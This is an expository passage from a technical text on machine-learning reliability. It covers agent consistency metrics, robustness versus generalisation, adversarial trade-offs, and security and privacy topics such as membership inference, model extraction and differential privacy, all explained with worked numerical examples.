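A program could pass both tests by judging that no two questions ever mean the same thing. Its verdict would never depend on the order of the questions, and it would never accept the two equivalences that would require it to accept a third. RoBERTa came close to this on one type of question. It wrongly judged that the two questions differed in meaning in every test pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?"

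### Consistency and accuracy in AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from accuracy in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others because of errors in the benchmark. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. They also used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task.

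For a task with a success rate of p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The formula rescales the chance that two runs have the same result, p² + (1 − p)², so that an even split gives 0 instead of 0.5.

An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results site, explains the mistake, which four readers noticed. The researchers had divided an estimate of the variance by the largest variance possible at the same success rate. For four successes in five runs, this gave 0.20/0.16 = 1.25. Subtracting that from 1 gave a negative score, which the program replaced with zero.

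An agent that succeeds or fails by pure chance should get a corrected score of 0, but with only five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because chance sometimes produces lopsided results. The score also depends only on whether each run succeeds, so five different wrong answers count as perfectly consistent.

To measure sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues used the same accuracy ratio as in corruption tests, but replaced the corrupted inputs with paraphrased tasks and capped the ratio at 1. They did the same for changes of format, such as renamed data fields or different date formats. The next table uses Princeton's results for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean).

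| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible consistency at this accuracy | Wording ratio | Format ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.35 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.04 | 0.872 | 0.894 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.35 | 1.000 | 0.919 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four times in five but was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, because it mostly failed on the same tasks each time. It also had a perfect wording ratio. The least accurate agent on the tracker's overall leaderboard (16.7 per cent) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy has only 0.55.

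Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If the average success rate is a, the score can't be below (2a − 1)², which it reaches when every task has the same success rate. An agent with an accuracy of 95 per cent therefore scores at least 0.81, while one at 50 per cent can score anything from 0 to 1. Judged against the minimum for each model's accuracy, GPT-5.2's 0.795 is more impressive than Claude 3 Haiku's 0.761.

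The wording ratio does not reflect changes that cancel out. An agent that solves 13 of the 26 tasks in their original wording and only the other 13 when they are paraphrased has a ratio of 1, although the outcome of every task changed. GPT-5.2's ratio of 0.872 reflects a drop in accuracy from about 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models may be due to chance.

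Consistency also depends on the type of task. GPT-5.5's overall consistency, which also covers the agent's actions and use of resources, was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with an accuracy of 20.0 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with an accuracy of 74.7 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models can attempt a task in more ways, which makes their runs more varied. Agents also tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order.

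### When variation is acceptable

Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases and refuses it in the other two. Customers in the same position get different treatment, and the company may face legal claims. But a brainstorming agent is of little use if it produces the same ideas every time. Taking different routes to the same result can also be acceptable and may help an agent get around an unexpected obstacle, though it makes the agent's work harder to audit. Inconsistency does less harm when a person checks each output before it takes effect, as programmers do with suggested code.

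*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues against deterministic inference in general. That seems too sweeping, because developers need to reproduce a fault to debug it, and a company can use deterministic inference for handling refunds while letting outputs vary for brainstorming.

Variation between runs can also improve accuracy when the answers are combined by majority vote. If each run is right 80 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, the majority answer of three runs is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 per cent of the time. Three identical runs would give no improvement. But if each run is right only 40 per cent of the time and there are two possible answers, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2 per cent while making the answers more consistent.

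Disagreement between runs also shows that a model is uncertain. If the assistant's model assigns a probability of 51 per cent to "30" and 49 per cent to "80", greedy decoding on a fully deterministic system produces 30 every time. The driver sees perfectly consistent answers, but a slight rewording of the question could change the answer to 80. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers with enough computing power evaluate models with random sampling over many runs and report the average with error bars.

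## How robustness differs from generalisation to unseen data

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on test data, which shows how well it generalises to pictures it has not seen before. A network can score very well and still fail when someone changes the pictures slightly, and a useless network can be perfectly stable. Generalisation and robustness are still mathematically linked, and training for one often affects the other.

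### What stays fixed

I.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) generalisation means low error on new data drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. The distribution specifies how often each picture occurs, P(X), and how likely each label is to be correct for a given picture, P(Y | X).

Out-of-distribution generalisation means low error on data from a different distribution than the training data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two ways the distribution can change. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, as when a car moves to a snowier region. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when the road authority swaps the meanings of two signs.

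| Property | What stays fixed | What changes | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I.i.d. generalisation | The distribution | The particular pictures drawn from it | A low error on the new pictures |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | The trained network | The distribution | A low error on pictures from the new distribution |
| Robustness | Everything the modifier does not affect | The modifier, within its domain | A target that moves no further than the tolerance |

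Freiesleben and Grote give examples of medical models that passed the usual test but failed in use. One diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by relying on hooks at the edges of the images, which other hospitals' images might lack. Another graded a diabetic eye disease as well as certified specialists during development, but could not grade many images from clinics in Thailand because they were taken in poor lighting.

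They prefer "robustness" to "out-of-distribution generalisation" because the second term doesn't specify which new distribution matters, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must do well on the old distribution too. It also covers only performance, while robustness can concern a single prediction or an explanation. Their definition of robustness includes a form of i.i.d. generalisation, in which accuracy is the target and the choice of test pictures is the modifier.

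The draft third part of ISO's series divides robustness by the system's intended domain of use. For a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany, in-domain robustness covers background noise and rare words. Out-of-domain robustness covers Austrian German, as well as familiar data in unfamiliar proportions, such as 80 per cent male speakers instead of half. Suppose the system recognises 95 per cent of men's words and 85 per cent of women's. Even if it transcribes each recording exactly as before, its accuracy is 90 per cent when men and women each supply half the speech, 93 per cent when men supply 80 per cent of it, and 87 per cent when women do.

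The draft is not entirely consistent about the boundary. It classifies differently distributed data as out-of-domain, but discusses robustness to distribution shift in its clause on in-domain assessment.

### Four invented classifiers

The next table gives invented results, in per cent, for four traffic-sign classifiers. A label is stable if no permitted perturbation changes it, whether or not it is correct.

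| Classifier | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | New pictures with a stable label | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: accurate and stable | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| B: accurate and fragile | 100 | 97 | 10 | 9 |
| C: always answers "stop" | 2 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| D: poor and unstable | 100 | 30 | 20 | 8 |

B has the highest accuracy on new pictures, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose it over A. C has the most stable labels. A has by far the highest robust accuracy, which requires a correct label under every permitted perturbation.

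Researchers also use "generalisation" to mean a small gap between error on training data and error on new data. By that definition, C generalises perfectly because its error is equally high on both. D, which has memorised its training pictures, has a gap of 70 percentage points.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

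robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unchanged pictures that the network mislabels. These pictures all count towards robust error, because leaving a picture alone is a permitted change. Boundary error is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) describes these as points a powerful adversary might get misclassified. No picture belongs to both groups, so ordinary error and boundary error add up exactly to robust error.

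| Classifier | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| C | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| D | 70 | 22 | 92 |

B, C and D have similar robust errors for different reasons. B's boundaries are too close to the pictures, C hasn't learned the task, and D has both problems. A developer who sees only a robust error of 91 or 98 per cent can't tell which problem to work on. Comparing the robust errors of two networks can also mislead, since the lower error may come entirely from better ordinary accuracy.

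### Whether a robust network has to be accurate

Freiesleben and Grote consider i.i.d. generalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They argue that a model that does badly under its training conditions has worse problems than a lack of robustness, and will most likely also do badly under a distribution shift.

Their formula does not contain this requirement. Classifier C is 2 per cent accurate in both clear air and fog, provided the mix of signs stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change and it meets any tolerance. They accept that robustness, as they define it, is relative to the model's initial state. Their argument shows that the robustness of a poor model is seldom worth studying, but not that a poor model can't be robust.

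*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* starts from the opposite position. Its first postulate is that robustness is independent of accuracy, so a constant classifier is always maximally robust. The basic measure for an input x is

ρ(x) = the probability that f(x′) = f(x)

where x′ is a random perturbation of x. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula. Versions for adversarial perturbations count only inputs for which this probability is 1.

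The disagreement is mostly about the target. Accuracy is irrelevant by definition if the target is the network's output, but it matters if the target is performance and the claim sets a minimum. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe robustness as complementary to generalisability, and they require that performance not fall below a permitted level. C's performance is below any sensible level even on unperturbed pictures.

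*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* also proves how the two targets are related:

accuracy after perturbation ≥ accuracy before − p − q

Here p is the probability that the perturbation changes the correct label, and q is the probability that it changes the network's label. If the network labelled a picture correctly, its label remains correct unless the perturbation changes one of these two labels. With an accuracy of 96 per cent, a p of 1 per cent and a q of 3 per cent, the accuracy after perturbation is at least 96 − 1 − 3 = 92 per cent.

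Stable outputs guarantee stable performance if the perturbation rarely changes the correct label. But performance can also stay the same when the outputs change. For example, a network that labels one half of the pictures correctly in clear air and only the other half correctly in fog has an accuracy of 50 per cent in both conditions, even though fog changes the label the network gives to every picture.

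Both sides can keep their definitions if they state the target of each claim. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), a tutorial on wireless systems, keeps two numbers for this reason. One limits how fast the loss can rise as conditions move away from those assumed, and the other sets the highest acceptable loss. C meets the first perfectly but fails the second. The ISO draft also uses both targets. It describes robustness as building on performance, but its stability property requires only that the output stay the same.

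### Measuring without correct labels

Testing whether a model's output stays the same doesn't require correct labels. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue that current evaluations have no theoretical justification for measuring robustness to covariate shift mainly through accuracy. They propose a measure based on posterior agreement, a theory for checking whether a model's conclusions match across two versions of the data.

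The theory centres on the overlap between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a network gives a clear picture a 90 per cent chance of being "30" and a 10 per cent chance of being "80". If it gives the foggy version the same probabilities, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it reverses them, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the probability of "30" falls to 60 per cent in the fog, the overlap is 0.58, although the predicted label and therefore the accuracy stay the same.

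Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on adversarial attacks and on data from new domains, and report that it separates models better than accuracy does. This makes it useful for comparing models that already work. But a network that predicts "stop" with complete confidence every time has an overlap of 1, so the measure cannot replace accuracy when deciding whether to use a network at all.

Labels are also scarce after deployment, when developers most want to know how well a model performs. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy and two other performance scores from a model's confidence. If a model is right on, say, 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives an 80 per cent probability, its average confidence on new data estimates its accuracy there. The method adapts this calculation to the new distribution.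 On more than 900 combinations of data sets and models from US census data, it gave the best estimates of all the methods compared.

Kivimäki (2025) notes in slides on the work that the method may fail under concept shift or when the new data include kinds of input absent from the old data. For example, if the road authority swaps the meanings of two signs, the network stays just as confident, but its accuracy on those signs falls to zero.

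### Algorithmic stability and robust algorithms

Training lowers a network's error on its training data more than its error on new data, and much of learning theory is about bounding the difference. One approach uses algorithmic stability, a property of the training procedure. A procedure is stable if removing or replacing one training example hardly changes the network it produces. In a common version, the loss on any example may change by at most a small number β.

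Stability limits the gap because each training example has little influence on the network, so the network's loss on it is close to what it would have been if the example had been kept for testing. For one simple kind of curve fitting with a penalty λ on large weights and target values between 0 and B, β is at most 2B²/(λn), where n is the number of examples. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.002.

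Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, compare nearby examples instead of nearly identical training sets. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust in their sense if it passes the following test:

1. Before seeing the training data, divide the space of all possible labelled pictures into K cells.
2. Train a network.
3. For each training example, compare its loss with the loss on every other possible example in the same cell.
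4. Check that no difference is larger than ε, which here is a difference in loss and not a radius.

If the training examples are i.i.d., then with probability at least 1 − δ

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

where M is the largest possible loss. With 100 cells, 10,000 examples, a loss of at most 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the second term is √((138.6 + 6.0)/10,000), or about 0.12. If ε is 0.02 and the training loss is 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.15.

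The two terms account for two possible differences between training data and new data. A new example's loss can differ from that of a training example in the same cell by at most ε. The new data may also fall into the cells in different proportions. If a cell holds 3 per cent of the training examples but only 2 per cent of new ones, the training loss gives that cell too much weight. The square root limits the sum of these discrepancies across all cells, and M is the most by which each unit of discrepancy can change the loss.

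An algorithm can be robust in this sense without being stable. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lasso, a method for fitting linear models that sets many weights to zero. If two input variables carry nearly the same information, removing one training example can make lasso switch from using one to using the other. The weights then change abruptly, even though both models may be insensitive to small changes in their inputs.

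### The number of cells

The bound is only useful if K is small compared with n, and K grows extremely fast with the number of input values. If every value lies between 0 and 1 and each cell is 0.1 wide, d values give 10ᵈ cells, even before dividing them by label. With 10,000 examples, the term added to ε is:

| Input values | Cells | Term added to ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
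| 4 | 10,000 | 1.18 |

A loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the bound is already uninformative for inputs of four values, far fewer than the 3,072 in a small colour picture.

Xu and Mannor left reducing this dependence as an open problem. Kawaguchi and colleagues replaced K with m, the number of cells that contain at least one training example. If C is the largest loss of the trained network, their term is

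C [ (√2 + 1) √(m ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2m ln(2K/δ) / n ]

K now appears only inside a logarithm. If 10,000 examples with four input values each occupy only m = 10 of the K = 10,000 cells, the term is 0.30 instead of 1.18. On the real image datasets tested, m was far smaller than K.

Even so, the improvement is not enough for raw pictures. For a picture with 3,072 values, K is 10³⁰⁷² and its natural logarithm is about 7,074. With 40,000 training pictures, the new term would be about 1.37 even if every picture fell into the same cell.

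Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried coarser cells, for example by reducing each picture to three numbers with a random projection. About 60,000 training pictures then occupied fewer than 30 of the 100 cells. They call their bound significantly tighter in this case too, but the formula above has larger constants than the old one. With 30 occupied cells and a loss of at most 1, the new term is 0.16 and the old one is 0.05. The new term would be smaller only if the pictures occupied one or two cells. The paper also has a sharper bound, which uses the average loss in each cell. Very different pictures can also share a coarse cell, which may make ε large.

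Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, found a problem with ε itself. Suppose 1 per cent of the pictures are too blurred to tell "30" from "80", and "30" is correct for 60 per cent of these. The best possible classifier answers "30" for all the blurred pictures and is wrong on 0.4 per cent of all pictures. But if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, one right and one wrong answer in the same cell are enough to make ε equal to 1, and the bound then gives no information about how well this classifier generalises.

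Than and colleagues therefore replace the worst cell with an average over cells, weighted by the number of training examples in each. In the example, a difference of 1 in cells that hold 1 per cent of the examples adds only 0.01 to the average. They tested their bounds on networks pretrained on ImageNet and report that two of the bounds were often below the trivial limit.

### Robust algorithms and fragile networks

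An algorithm that is robust in Xu and Mannor's sense can still produce a network that is easy to attack. The guarantee holds only inside cells that contain training examples, and an attacker can move an input out of its cell. A tiny change can push a picture that lies 0.001 from the edge of its cell into the next one, and if that cell contains no training example, the definition places no limit on the loss there. When the number of cells is extremely large, most of them contain no training examples.

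The definition also measures differences in loss, not whether answers are correct. If each cell contains examples with only one label, classifier C has the same loss on every example in a cell, so ε is zero. The bound then correctly implies that C will perform as badly on new pictures as it did in training.

Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for the gap to disappear as the training set grows. From this, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) concludes that weak robustness is fundamental to an algorithm's ability to generalise. The result still allows a network to be accurate on new data without resisting attacks. Ordinary image networks, like classifier B, are accurate on test pictures but fail under small chosen perturbations.

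### The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness

Many researchers have argued that making a classifier more resistant to attack reduces its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1 whose correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the attacker's radius. If the radius is 0.1, there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has an ordinary error of zero, but every input is close enough to a boundary for an attacker to change its label, so the robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50 per cent on both measures.

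This example depends on a radius so large that the permitted changes alter the correct label. With the same stripes and a radius of 0.01, only inputs within 0.01 of the nine boundaries can be moved across one, and the perfect classifier's robust error falls to 18 per cent. No classifier has a lower robust error, so the conflict disappears.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a more convincing example in 2018. In a version with convenient numbers, each input has one strong value, +1 or −1, which matches the class 95 per cent of the time. It also has 10,000 faint values, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.06.

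| Classifier uses | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average of the faint values | 99.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| The strong value | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

The average of the faint values has a mean of +0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it almost always has the right sign. But shifting every value by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03. The strong value can't change sign under such a small shift. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this data, however large, has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent if its accuracy is at least 99 per cent.

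The usual reply is that real classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In 2020, Yang and colleagues found that the closest test and training pictures from different classes in CIFAR-10 were about 0.22 apart in the L∞ norm, while the usual perturbation radius is 0.031. Because that distance is more than twice the radius, some function labels all these pictures correctly and robustly. Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the observed trade-off on training methods.

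The measurement of separation covers only the pictures in the collection, so it does not prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new ones. In Tsipras and colleagues' construction, two inputs from different classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one faint value, so any sample of ordinary size is also widely separated. Some function therefore fits the sample robustly, but no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs. Whether photographs resemble this construction is an empirical question. People recognise photographs accurately, and changes of eight brightness steps do not mislead them, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on many photographs.

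Other results show that the conflict depends on the setting. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) notes that work on the trade-off typically assumes perturbations that are small compared with the range of the inputs. In the setting it studies, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on test data whatever perturbation size is used in training. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* cites work in which the conflict arises only for attacks that produce unnatural inputs, while robustness to changes that keep pictures natural was compatible with generalisation.

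In practice, making a network more robust still lowers its accuracy on the original pictures, but by less than it once did. Zhang and colleagues turned their decomposition into a training method, TRADES, which penalises both wrong answers on the original pictures and any difference between the outputs for a picture and for its worst perturbation. A developer sets the balance between the two penalties. TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57 per cent, compared with at most 47 per cent for a group of earlier defences.

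Clean and robust accuracy have since risen together on CIFAR-10. Between a 2019 model and the record-holder on RobustBench's leaderboard, robust accuracy rose by about 16 points and clean accuracy rose from 89.69 to 93.6 per cent. The best ordinary networks exceed 99 per cent on clean pictures, so developers still give up about five points of clean accuracy for robustness. That gap reflects current methods and data and does not prove a permanent limit.

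### Robust overfitting

Robustness also has to generalise, because a network can resist attacks on its training pictures but fail under the same attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this in 2020 with adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for harmful changes to the pictures and adjusts the weights to withstand them.

Ordinary training of a large network can often continue for a long time without reducing accuracy on test data. In experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, but on test images it peaked partway through and then fell by several percentage points. This pattern, called robust overfitting, appeared on four image datasets and with both L∞ and L2 attacks.

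Stopping training at the peak was enough to match the gains of nearly all the newer training methods of the time, including TRADES. Some of the apparent progress had therefore come from comparing new methods with older ones that had trained for too long. A fair comparison needs the same stopping rule for every method and a separate set of pictures for choosing when to stop, because choosing on the test pictures makes the reported score too high.

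### Effective robustness under natural shift

Ordinary accuracy predicts robustness to natural changes in the data much better than it predicts robustness to attacks. Across many such changes, models that are more accurate on the original test data are also more accurate on the new data, and plotting one accuracy against the other gives nearly a straight line once the percentages are rescaled. This pattern fits Freiesleben and Grote's expectation that a poor model will also perform poorly under a shift.

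This line is the baseline for what Taori and colleagues call effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts. They fitted the line to models trained in the standard way on ImageNet. If such models with a clean accuracy of 80 per cent typically score 69 per cent on the new pictures, a model with the same clean accuracy that scores 75 per cent has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that improves from 80 to 85 per cent on clean pictures and moves up the line gains accuracy but no effective robustness. Few of the models they tested were clearly above the line.

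OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, had a far larger effect. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, without training on ImageNet's labels. The table compares it with a ResNet-101 that was trained on those labels and has the same ImageNet accuracy. The figures are percentages.

| Pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| A newly collected version of ImageNet | 64.3 | 70.1 |
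| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |

A test on ImageNet alone would have rated the two models as equal. The difference on sketches was 35 points.

It is less clear that CLIP handles *unfamiliar* pictures better. Its 400 million training images came from the web and include many sketches, so a sketch may differ from the ResNet's training data but not from CLIP's. Li and colleagues raised the same problem for artificial corruptions in 2025. Effective robustness therefore compares models fairly only if they had similar training data, or if the tester only wants to know which model will do better on the new pictures.

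Researchers have since found that the rate at which two models agree often follows nearly the same line as accuracy. A tester can measure agreement on unlabelled pictures from the new distribution and use the slope to estimate accuracy there. This works only for shifts in which accuracy follows a line, which excludes adversarial attacks on a network like B.

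## Confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system

A classifier can give correct, stable labels while the system around it fails. For example, a competitor might copy the network, a stranger might find out whose photographs it was trained on, or an overloaded computer might label a road sign after the car has passed it. Information security groups such failures under three aims, known as the CIA triad: confidentiality (protecting secrets), integrity (keeping data and behaviour uncorrupted) and availability (keeping the service usable).

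Suppose the maker of the traffic-sign classifier trains it on photographs that drivers send in, and also sells access to it over the internet. The table gives one example of each failure for four parts of this system.

| Part of the system | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A stranger learns that a certain driver contributed | Someone plants wrong labels | Someone deletes the photographs before retraining |
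| Weights | A competitor copies them | A memory fault changes one | The maker loses the only copy |
| Interfaces | Answers to queries reveal the weights | A sticker changes a label | A flood of requests shuts out customers |
| Computing | A program on the same chip observes the calculation | A doctored software library alters the scores | A power cut stops the server |

Integrity makes sense for the network alone, but availability doesn't. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) calls availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". The network alone is a mathematical function, which has no response time until a machine computes it.

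### Three claims in the same form

Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition of robustness can express each aim. The limits in this table are invented.

| Aim | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | Accuracy on stop signs | The training set | Any 250 added pictures | A fall of 1 percentage point |
| Confidentiality | The probability of each network that training could produce | One driver's photographs | Present or absent, whatever they show | A factor of 2.72 |
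| Availability | Time from picture to label | The picture | Any picture the camera can send | A rise of 10 milliseconds |

Integrity concerns correct behaviour, which a manipulated input or an altered weight can also compromise. Testers measure it by manipulating inputs, retraining on poisoned data or flipping bits. They can also check whether a file has changed, which doesn't require running the network. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and whoever downloads the file computes it again and compares the results. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks *Adversarial Machine Learning*, recommends this check for training sets that consist of lists of web addresses, because an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

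The fingerprint has to come from a trusted source. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, point out that a checksum sent along with a message detects accidental corruption but not deliberate tampering, because an attacker can recompute the checksum after altering the message. A matching fingerprint also proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, so if the publisher's data was already poisoned, the copy is too.

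Fingerprints and accuracy tests reflect two meanings of integrity. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Taken literally, this doesn't cover a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker doesn't modify the system. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) also requires the outputs to be as expected, so a sticker that makes the network misread the sign violates integrity. Robustness claims need this broader definition because a network can make such errors even when its weights are unchanged.

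### Membership inference

A network usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on new ones, and an attacker can exploit the difference. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a medical scan, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on its own patients, the answer reveals whether the person was a patient there. The simplest attack, which NIST credits to Yeom and colleagues, works like this:

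1. Run the model on the record and compute the loss.
2. Compare the loss with a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.
3. Answer "member" if the loss is below the threshold.

This attack misclassifies easy pictures as members of the training set, because every network has a low loss on them. A more careful attacker trains many similar networks, some with the picture and some without, and checks which group the target network resembles, but this takes far more computing.

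A tester runs the attack on known members and non-members. The detection rate is the share of members it identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. The advantage is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for guessing.

A low advantage can hide a serious leak. An attack that flags 60 per cent of members and 50 per cent of non-members has an advantage of 10 points, but its answers are unreliable. An attack that flags 5 per cent of members and 0.01 per cent of non-members has an advantage of about 5 points, but if members and non-members are equally common, 99.8 per cent of the people it flags are members. Testers should therefore report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

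Large language models leak less through membership inference than small image classifiers do. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested the more computationally demanding type of attack on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than chance, but in practical settings it ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

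### Recovering the training data

Other attacks recover the content of the training data. Model inversion searches for an input that fits a class especially well. According to NIST, the result resembles the training pictures of that class but isn't one of them. For traffic signs this reveals nothing secret, because their appearance is public, but in a face recogniser with one class per person, a typical picture of the class may be enough to identify someone.

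Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least one half for about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. To reach one half over 50 tokens, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average.

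The model had memorised very little of most other books. Average memorisation across the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorised of the most exposed text. Famous books appear on the web many times, in whole or in quotation, so this result doesn't show that a private letter would be as easy to extract.

### Copying the model through its answers

Model extraction targets the network itself. The attacker sends queries, records the answers and uses them to work out the weights or train a copy. Finding the weights of a linear model takes only a little algebra. Suppose a service returns the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ + c for any input (x₁, x₂). The input (0, 0) returns c, (1, 0) returns 3 + c and (0, 1) returns 4 + c, so three queries reveal the whole model. A linear model for pictures with 3,072 values would take 3,073 queries.

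Deep networks are hard to copy exactly. Queries can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function, such as two with the same hidden units in a different order. NIST therefore describes exact extraction as impossible, and cites a proof that even finding an equivalent network is computationally infeasible in general. Attackers usually settle for a copy that does the task about as well. They can also extract information about the model by measuring the electromagnetic signals that a chip emits, or by using Rowhammer memory faults.

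A tester can measure this risk by counting the queries needed to train a copy that agrees with the original on, say, 95 per cent of new pictures. Limiting queries makes the attack harder, but NIST warns that determined attackers can get around such limits.

A copy also helps with other attacks, because the attacker can compute its gradients and search for harmful inputs offline.

### Differential privacy

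Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result of a computation. It is a stability condition on the training procedure. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a data set into a network, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible networks,

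Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε is a limit on leakage, often called the privacy budget, rather than a radius. If ε is 1, adding, removing or replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72.

A simple case is publishing how many of 1,000 drivers photographed a particular street. One driver can change the count by at most 1. The publisher adds random noise from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e with every step of 1 away from the centre. One driver's data can therefore change the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e, so ε is 1. The published count is typically off by about 1, a negligible error if the true count is 412.

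Training a network this way is harder because each picture influences the weights many times. The usual method limits how much any one picture can contribute to each adjustment of the weights, then adds noise to the adjustment. The noise generally lowers accuracy.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be the set of networks for which the attacker answers "member". The probability that training produces a network in S is the false-alarm rate if the person's record wasn't used, and the detection rate if it was. With ε = 1 and 1 per cent false alarms, the detection rate is therefore at most 2.72 × 1 per cent, or 2.7 per cent. Applying the same inequality to the answer "not a member" gives another limit, which is stricter when ε is large.

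| Privacy budget ε | Highest possible detection rate with 1 per cent false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 | 2.7 per cent |
| 3 | 20.1 per cent |
| 5 | 99.3 per cent |

Privacy budgets used in practice are often large. NIST reports that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61, which allows a factor of about 330 million. At that level, the formula rules out almost nothing. The actual leakage may be far smaller than this bound, which is calculated for the worst case.

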